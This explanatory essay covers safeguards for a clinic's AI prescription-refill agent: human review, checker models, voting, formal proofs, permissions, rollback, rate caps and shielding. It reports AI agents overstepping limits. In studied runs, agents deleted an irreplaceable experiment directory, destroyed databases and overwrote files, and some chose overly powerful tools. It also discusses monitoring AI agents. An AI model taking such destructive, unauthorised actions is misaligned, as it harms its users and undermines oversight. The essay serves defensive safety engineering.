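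Models may not act on the confidence they report. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, models could answer or pass, and they lost 2 points for a wrong answer, so passing made sense only below 67% confidence. But they still passed 27% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 90 or higher. Writing "act only if you are 99% sure" in the refill agent's instructions therefore doesn't replace measuring what it does.

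Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but their argument is mathematical, and they didn't train a model under the scoring they propose to see how much it would help. A model also has to be able to identify its doubtful answers.

### Do people catch the errors?

So far we have assumed that the pharmacist misses only 5% of the errors that reach her. Research on people who supervise machines suggests that she would miss more.

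In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts and less practice at them. They also have to watch for rare failures, and she cited research showing that even motivated people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A pharmacist who sees only the requests the agent couldn't resolve may gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

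On the other hand, deferral means that a larger share of the requests the reviewer sees contain errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the pharmacist reviewed all 1,000 requests, 1.2% would contain an error. Among the 100 deferred requests, 8.4% do, so she is more likely to stay alert.

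#### Clinicians given wrong advice

The pharmacist may also see the agent's proposed dose, which could mislead her. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

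Explaining a model's advice may not help people much in catching its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave written cases to 457 clinicians, who were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly change their accuracy.

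Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's suggestions to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw suggestions with errors planted in half the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who saw suggestions without the errors.

These tests used prepared cases, and the clinicians had no warning about which suggestions were doubtful. A deferred request carries such a warning, so the pharmacist may do better. The clinic could also have her choose a dose before she sees the agent's. If she still missed half of the errors referred to her, she would miss 4.2 a day instead of 0.42, and the daily total would rise from about four to nearly eight. Under Chow's rule, the agent should then defer less, with the threshold dropping from 99% to 98%, because a review that catches half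 the errors is worth half as much.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Sethi calculates the benefit of an intervention as the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong. About 92 of the 100 deferred requests are already correct. If the pharmacist wrongly changed 1% of these, she would add 0.9 errors a day, more than twice as many as she misses at the 5% rate.

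#### Too much to review

People who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests. Prescribers already have this problem with software that warns them about drug interactions and allergies. In a 2006 review of research on these warnings, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the overrides were probably justified, but when most warnings are unimportant, clinicians can easily dismiss an important one.

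*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment.

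The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. The company's automated reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end, may have made up for the lost human attention, or programmers may not have found some of the defects yet. He and colleagues caution that reversals are a crude measure of quality. To find out whether its own reviews are also getting less attention, the clinic should record how long each one takes and how often the pharmacist changes something, and occasionally plant an error to see whether she catches it.

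#### When every car asks for help

Average workload is a poor guide if many cases become doubtful at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis facing dark traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some cars froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage affected nearly a third of the city and produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested, and Waymo eventually suspended the service. Stanford CIS points out that some taxis were blocking others, so staff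 who dealt with each car separately might have struggled to clear them.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a person.

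The refill agent could cause a similar backlog. If each review takes three minutes, 100 deferred requests fill five hours of the pharmacist's day. If the hospital's letters stopped arriving and the agent deferred all 1,000 requests as a result, reviewing them would take 50 hours. The clinic needs to know in advance who else can help and which patients can safely wait. It should also sort the queue by urgency rather than arrival time, so that someone about to run out of epilepsy medicine isn't left at the back.

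## Checking and correcting work before it takes effect

Deferral sends the pharmacist the 100 requests a day that the refill agent is least confident about. The agent handles the other 900 without her and gets 3.6 of them wrong, on the invented figures used so far. To catch those errors before they reach the record, the clinic needs a checker, which is a second model, program or proof tool that examines work before it takes effect. The evidence suggests that even capable agents rarely check their own work as they go along.

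### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. In 1,851 the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it repaired software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs took about 30 steps on average, and the longest took 200.

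Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third person settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led the task away from a solution. Reading an unhelpful file didn't count. The two annotators agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

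About 1,120 runs contained an identifiable first mistake. The agent recovered and completed the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning. When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because an error message had appeared. They caught a mistake with nothing visibly broken in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues relied on AI models to judge what the agents had noticed, and describe the findings on recovery and detection as directional.

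Mistakes also clustered. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%, or 13.7 and 10.9 times as high. Some of this increase would appear even if one error never caused another, because hard tasks contain more errors throughout. But if half of all tasks had a 1% error rate per step and half had 10%, as in an earlier example, a step would be only 1.7 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step. Only a far more extreme mixture would produce a factor of 11, so agents are probably building on their own mistakes.

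Whether an agent recovered depended more on its environment than on whether it noticed its mistake. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still completed 72% of those tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but completed only 19%. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. This suggests that telling the refill agent to double-check its work would help less than giving it a prescription form that rejects a bad entry and explains why.

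Checking only how a run ends is also not enough, because about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

In some runs, the agent did harm and still passed. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases. Two AI judges gave different estimates, 3 and 14, of how many solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. Either number is a small share of 2,518 runs, but a test of only the final result would not have caught any of these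 cases.

The annotators labeled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps because those actions did not prevent the agent from completing its task. A checker that evaluates only whether a step helps the task would therefore miss about half of them. The clinic's checker should also evaluate what else the step changes.

### Can another model find the mistake?

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They gave six leading models each complete run and asked them to name the step where it first went wrong. The table shows how often the models named the exact step in runs that contained a mistake.

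| Model | Software repair | Terminal work | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |

In both the software and the terminal runs, every model found the first mistake less than a third of the time. Their answers were often close, and GPT-5.5's score on software repair rises to 49% if an answer within three steps of the mistake counts as correct. The models did better on the biology runs, probably because those runs were much shorter, about 10 steps on average, though only 38 of them contained a mistake.

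The researchers report that models are much better at telling whether a run failed at all. They measure this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that the model flagged). The best models scored 88% on terminal work and 70% on software repair. A judge that flagged every run without reading it would score almost as well, with 86% on terminal work and 68% on software repair, because so many of the runs in the benchmark had failed, including three-quarters of the terminal runs.

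The judges also made different kinds of error. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs. A clinic that switched from one judge to the other would notice a large change in the pharmacist's workload before any change in safety.

The refill agent's checker would have an easier task than these judges because it would compare one proposed prescription with one patient's record instead of working out which of 30 steps had caused a problem.

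#### Scout

It seems that a small model can learn to locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. It first learned to imitate written explanations of which steps were wrong, then trained on its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

Scout's reward was mostly the share of correct steps that it labelled correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labelled wrong. Approving every step scores zero on this product, but would score one half if the two shares were averaged. This matters because a model can easily learn to approve everything when most steps are correct. On runs kept out of its training, Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models did.

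The researchers then had Scout choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The rate was 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 80.9% when Gemini 3 Flash chose, the latter slightly worse than a single attempt. Scout's gains were smaller on software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and biology (50.1% to 53.2%). These smaller gains may be a better guide to what a new user should expect, because the Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight tasks and most of Scout's training data came from the same kind of work.

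Choosing among attempts works only if the rejected ones do no damage. The refill agent would have to draft several prescriptions before saving one, and the method would still fail if every draft was wrong.

### Voting on every step

When choosing between whole runs, an early mistake can spread through the rest of a run before it is caught. Another approach is to correct errors at each step, before the next begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER and a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1 mini.

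Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER works like this:

1. Each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions, and it returns the next move and the new positions.
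2. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it.
3. It keeps asking for replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning answer to the next call and forgets the rest.

Suppose each vote has a chance p of being right, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree on the same answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is:

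1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, so that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it equals the odds that the right answer wins.

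If each vote is right 99% of the time, an answer that leads by one vote has 99 to 1 odds of being right, and each additional vote in its lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
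| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A task 99 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger. In the experiment, the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, and with k set to 3 the system made every move correctly.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped more than the number discarded suggests, because it removed many of the errors that votes shared. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, usually because the model had become confused and was reasoning in circles. When the researchers counted the long replies instead and repaired the badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

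#### Why the puzzle suits the method

Each step of the Towers of Hanoi has one right move, so a program can count votes by looking for identical answers. The steps are all about equally hard, and everything the model needs to know fits into a few lines. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before starting the full run. They also gave the model the strategy. A short computer program can solve the same puzzle, but the researchers wanted to test whether a model could follow a plan for a very long time, not whether it could devise one.

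Open-ended work often lacks these features. Two good summaries of a hospital letter will use different words, so checking whether they agree takes judgement, which can be wrong. It may also be unclear how to divide the task into small steps, or whether the chosen steps are the right ones. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that works out the steps itself, but they tested it on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers.

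Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. In an earlier example, the model gave the right dose a probability of only 40% for ten of its patients. With k set to 3, voting would pick the right dose for those patients 23% of the time, so it would make the agent less accurate for the patients it already handled worst.

One step of the puzzle took 18 votes to settle, though nothing obvious distinguished it from the million others. The right answer won. In two of the wrong replies that the paper reproduces, the model had read a stack from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disc for the top one.

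### Do different models make different mistakes?

The refill agent gets 99.9% of its steps right. If its errors were independent, voting with a lead of two would leave about 1.2 wrong requests in 100,000. But if a tenth of its errors were misconceptions that it repeated on every vote, voting couldn't remove those, and about 120 requests in 100,000 would still go wrong, 100 times as many.

The natural response is to collect votes from different models. Engineers tried something similar decades ago by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program to determine whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor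 missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had made some of the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and said only that the technique might improve reliability less than the theory predicted.

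Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common shared mistake was again geometric. Many programs, across all three languages, drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

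Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total for all programs, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The other programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped much more by outvoting the one bad program than by correcting mistakes that many programs shared.

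Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference, which is evidence against Meyerson and colleagues' suggestion that rewording a prompt could make errors less alike. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the edge of the permitted range. For a clinic, the equivalent would be rare drugs and unusual doses, where it most needs a second opinion.

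#### How much is another opinion worth?

The same problem appears when models answer questions or judge work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one.

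A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones.

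Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent models. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event will make almost any forecaster wrong in the same direction.

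Using better models may not stop a checker from making the same errors as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or a basic design. A more accurate checker will still make fewer errors in total, but the agent may also make a larger share of them.

### A checker for the refill agent

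Suppose the clinic has a second model read the record and the proposed prescription for each of the 900 requests the agent handles. If this checker flags a problem, the request goes to the pharmacist. The agent gets 3.6 of these requests wrong each day, or 0.36% of the full 1,000. The miss rates below are invented.

| Checker | Errors it misses | Errors left per day | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
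| None | 100% | 3.6 | 0.36% |
| Errors unrelated to the agent's | 10% | 0.36 | 0.036% |
| Errors correlated with the agent's | 40% | 1.44 | 0.144% |

Because of the correlation, four times as many errors remain, though even the weaker checker removes more than half of all errors. These figures leave out requests that the pharmacist reviews and gets wrong. They also cover errors of every kind, while the clinic's target of one in 100,000 (0.001%) covers only wrong drugs and doses that reach a patient.

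The same checker could miss few errors in testing and many in use. Suppose a clinic's checker misses 5% of errors on clear records and 75% on confusing ones. If the clinic tests it with planted errors, nearly all of them on clear records, it might appear to miss fewer than 10%. But if half of the AI agent's own errors involve confusing records, the checker would miss 40% of the agent's errors in use. The clinic should therefore first collect real mistakes from the agent's trial runs and test the checker on those.

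False alarms also add to the pharmacist's work. A checker that wrongly flagged 2% of the correct prescriptions would add about 18 requests a day to the 100 she already reviews.

The clinic can try to make the two models' errors less alike. The checker should probably come from a different developer, and the clinic can compare several candidates, because some pairs of models in Nogueira and colleagues' tests had errors that overlapped much less than others. The checker should see the original record without the agent's notes, since the notes may contain the error it is looking for, and Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer harmful actions when it could read the model's reasoning. The checker could also work out a dose before seeing the agent's, and ordinary code could then compare the two.

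None of this would justify assuming that the models fail independently and multiplying their error rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft software needs. The clinic's target is less strict, but the clinic faces a similar difficulty because cases where both models fail are the rarest in its data.

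### Checks that don't need a model

A clinic can avoid misconceptions shared by the agent and its checker by using ordinary code for some checks. The code isn't trained on the same text as the agent, and it applies the same rule every time.

The simplest is a type check, which tests whether a value is the right kind. The dose field might accept only a number followed by a unit from a fixed list, so a bare "5" would fail. A range check then tests whether the value is plausible. If the usual dose of a drug is 5 to 20 mg, the form can reject 100 mg and so catch a misplaced decimal point, no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is. Code can also run the date-of-birth and blood-test checks mentioned earlier.

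Programmers can also test the result of an action. Before the clinic commits a change, a program can make it in a copy of the record, read it back, and confirm that exactly one prescription has changed. This check would catch the double supply caused by a form that times out. Feedback of this kind helped many of the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' runs recover.

These checks catch only the errors that someone wrote a rule for. A check that allows 5 to 20 mg will pass a dose of 20 mg for a patient who should get 10 mg. A narrower range based on the patient's last dose would stop that error, but it would also stop every change a doctor intended, and someone would have to review those. If the limits come from a table of adult doses, they will be wrong for children.

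#### Machine-checked proofs

Tests are also limited because they cover only the inputs tried. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests widely used open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A program can pass years of fuzzing and still crash on an input that was never generated.

A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work, which made them impractical for most software.

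*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than any person could read, but a proof checker can verify them. This program tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If Claude makes an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof, even if the argument would have persuaded other language models. The clinic's model-based checker could accept such an argument.

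People still have to read the statement the proof establishes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. A library could meet this standard and still give wrong answers. For example, a dose calculator could multiply every result by ten without crashing.

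It would be more useful to the clinic if programmers could prove that the software between the agent and the record never saves a dose above the drug's listed maximum. The limit would then hold whatever the agent wrote, even on a request unlike any in testing, as long as the agent had no other way to change the record.

The proof would not show that the listed maximum was right or that the agent had opened the right patient's record. It also could not show that the agent had understood a hospital letter, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a letter means.

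## Limiting the damage when an error gets through

Even with a checker, some of the refill agent's errors will reach the record. The clinic can use permissions, backups and simple software to limit the harm, none of which rely on the model's judgement. These measures suit accidental errors, and the clinic would need stronger ones against an agent that was trying to get around them.

### Limiting access

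The simplest measure is to give the agent only the access its task needs. An agent that can't delete records won't delete one by mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which to set limits: which tools the agent sees, when it may use them, what it may do with them, how much data they return, and what access it may pass on to another agent. For example, the refill agent's one tool for changing prescriptions might work only at the last step and only for the patient who sent the request.

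Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct this through instructions and training. Both methods still let the model choose the more powerful tool, which removing the tool would prevent.

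Test and live systems should also have separate passwords, because development work reached live data in both the Replit and PocketOS incidents. If someone mistakenly enters the live database's address in the test settings, the test password won't open the database. This protection fails if the live password is in a file the agent can read.

Too little access also causes errors. A refill agent that can't open hospital letters will miss dose changes, so the clinic should count how often its restrictions block legitimate work.

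### Rehearsing changes and undoing them

An agent can rehearse a whole task, not just a single change, in a copy of the record. This prevents half-finished work, such as cancelling an old prescription and then failing before writing the new one.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's changes in a copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the changes and messages together, and either releases them all or discards them all. In one test, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder the agent was allowed to use. Cordon discarded the deletions because their number exceeded a limit.

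The agent completed the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks without Cordon and in none with it, though the researchers designed the tasks themselves. Cordon undid a failed step in about 4 milliseconds. Git's ordinary restore commands typically left 73 differences behind, because they ignore files that git doesn't track. When a person had to approve the risky actions, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

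Undoing an error can also help an agent finish its task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point, restoring both the files and the agent's working memory and adding a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the researchers restored the agent's memory but not the files, the success rate was only 43.9%, worse than with no rewinding. Agents in these tests got feedback on which requirement they had failed, and the refill agent would rarely get such clear feedback. AgentRewind also can't reverse anything outside the agent's own files, such as a message to a pharmacy.

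#### What can the clinic undo?

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an exact undo requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider having already seen or acted on the change. The clinic could hold each renewal for an hour before sending it to the pharmacy, giving staff and software more time to catch a mistake while they can still undo it.

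Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo, which is more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read. The ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, and agreed with about half of the draft ratings in it.

Restoring an old copy can also erase other people's work. Suppose the agent writes a wrong dose at 10:00 and a doctor adds an allergy to the same record at 10:05. Restoring the copy from 9:59 would correct the dose but delete the allergy. The clinic should reverse only the agent's own change. If someone has edited the same entry since, the clinic should ask a person to decide what to do.

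Backups need a password that the agent doesn't have, because the command that deleted PocketOS's database also hid its ordinary backups. If the clinic copies the record every night and regularly tests that it can restore the copy, it would lose at most a day of changes in a mass deletion.

### Caps on spending and rate

Without a cap, the damage from a runaway agent depends on how fast it works and how long it takes someone to notice. If the refill agent got stuck in a loop and changed ten prescriptions a second, it could alter the records of 20,000 patients in 33 minutes.

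A cap makes the worst case calculable:

most records changed = cap per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If the clinic allows 150 changes in any 60 minutes, and staff check the log every two hours, the agent can change at most 300 records before someone stops it. At three minutes each, a pharmacist could review all 300 in 15 hours. The clinic can also limit the harm from each change, for example by capping every renewal at 28 days' supply.

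If the cap's count resets on the hour, the agent could make 150 changes at 9:59 and another 150 at 10:00. If each copy of the agent has its own count, ten copies could make ten times as many changes. The software that counts changes also has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it.

A spending cap limits the damage from errors by an agent that pays for outside services. A cap on repair attempts limits how far an agent can build on its own mistake.

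Caps on the number of changes do little about errors that accumulate slowly. An agent that misunderstands one rare drug might make one error a day and never come near a limit of 150 changes an hour. These caps also can't stop a single fatal dose, so the clinic needs limits on what each change can be.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and vehicles often want to use a controller that is too complex to verify. In 2001, Lui Sha described a solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

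The complex controller runs most of the time. If a simple monitor predicts that the system is about to leave the safe region, it switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified, so they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before anything goes wrong, because a system that is still safe may already be unrecoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on.

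Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is:

speed² / (2 × braking) = 400/10 = 40 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, it also has to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. If that controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car will cover another 2 metres and then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the backup should take over when the obstacle is about 43.2 metres away. At 42 metres, waiting for one more check could make a crash unavoidable.

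When other cars are moving, the monitor needs a more general test. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates everywhere its own car could soon be and everywhere an opposing car could be, and switches to the backup if the two areas overlap.

A cautious monitor will sometimes switch away from the complex controller when it would have handled the situation safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the two controllers share information, partly to reduce these unnecessary switches.

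### Shielding

Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. The shield checks each action the system proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. The system then continues.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Building a shield doesn't require knowing how the learner works, and shielding improved learning in most of the experiments. But someone has to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when.

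Like a Simplex monitor, a shield sometimes has to check several steps ahead, because a harmless-looking action can leave the system with no safe next action. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that monitors for language-model agents give guarantees only for the next step or shortly after it. *ProbGuard* (2025) is designed to check further ahead by estimating the chance that a run will become unsafe. It reduced unsafe outcomes from 41% to 2.6% for an embodied agent (one that acts in a physical or simulated space).

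#### Rules for an airline's agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a simple shield on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that its written policy forbids. As a result, 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message.

Reddy and colleagues added four rules, which ordinary code checked before each change to the database. One rule blocked cancellations that the policy doesn't allow. The model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and they found almost the same gain when they repeated the experiment. The model's chance of succeeding on all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The more capable gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that experiment. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026)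 found similar benefits from rules on the airline tasks, where success rose by 15 percentage points and wrongful actions fell by 19.

The rules varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked something, and it accounted for nearly all of the gain. A rule about baggage was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. The clinic should therefore test its own rules on past requests before it lets them block new ones, and have a pharmacist review what they would have stopped.

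#### What Simplex and shielding require

Both methods need a definition of "safe" that a program can check, such as a maximum dose. The definition also depends on accurate information, so if a child's recorded weight is wrong, a dose limit based on it will be wrong too.

Rules that block an agent's actions also need a fallback that works. In one of the airline tasks, a rule kept blocking the agent's action, and the agent failed all five attempts because it never found another way. The clinic can send a blocked renewal to the pharmacist if she has time to deal with it.

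The designers also have to decide what happens if the safeguard breaks. Reddy and colleagues' software let a change through if a rule crashed, to avoid blocking good work. The clinic should instead hold a prescription if a dose check crashes, because a delay is usually less harmful than an unchecked prescription.

A weak fallback can undo much of the benefit of a good monitor. Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors a year, the monitor misses 1% of them, and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases it receives. The monitor's misses cause one accident a year, and the fallback's failures cause about one more.

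### When stopping is dangerous

The easiest fallback is to stop. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it becomes safe by shutting down, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault.

| System | What happens if it stops | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Usually only lost production | Close the valves and cool the tank |
| Refill agent, most drugs | The request waits | Send the case to the pharmacist |
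| Refill agent, epilepsy medicine | The patient may run out and have a seizure | Supply a few days at the last dose a doctor approved, and alert the pharmacist |
| Car in fast traffic | Another car may hit it | Stay in lane, slow down and pull over where there is room |
| Ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | Give breaths at a fixed rate and volume, and sound an alarm |

A fail-safe system needs only a reliable way to shut down, but a fail-operational one needs a second controller that can do a basic version of the job. The second controller should have its own sensors and power where possible, so that one fault doesn't disable both controllers. Designers have to test it as carefully as the main system, since people's lives may depend on it for minutes or hours.

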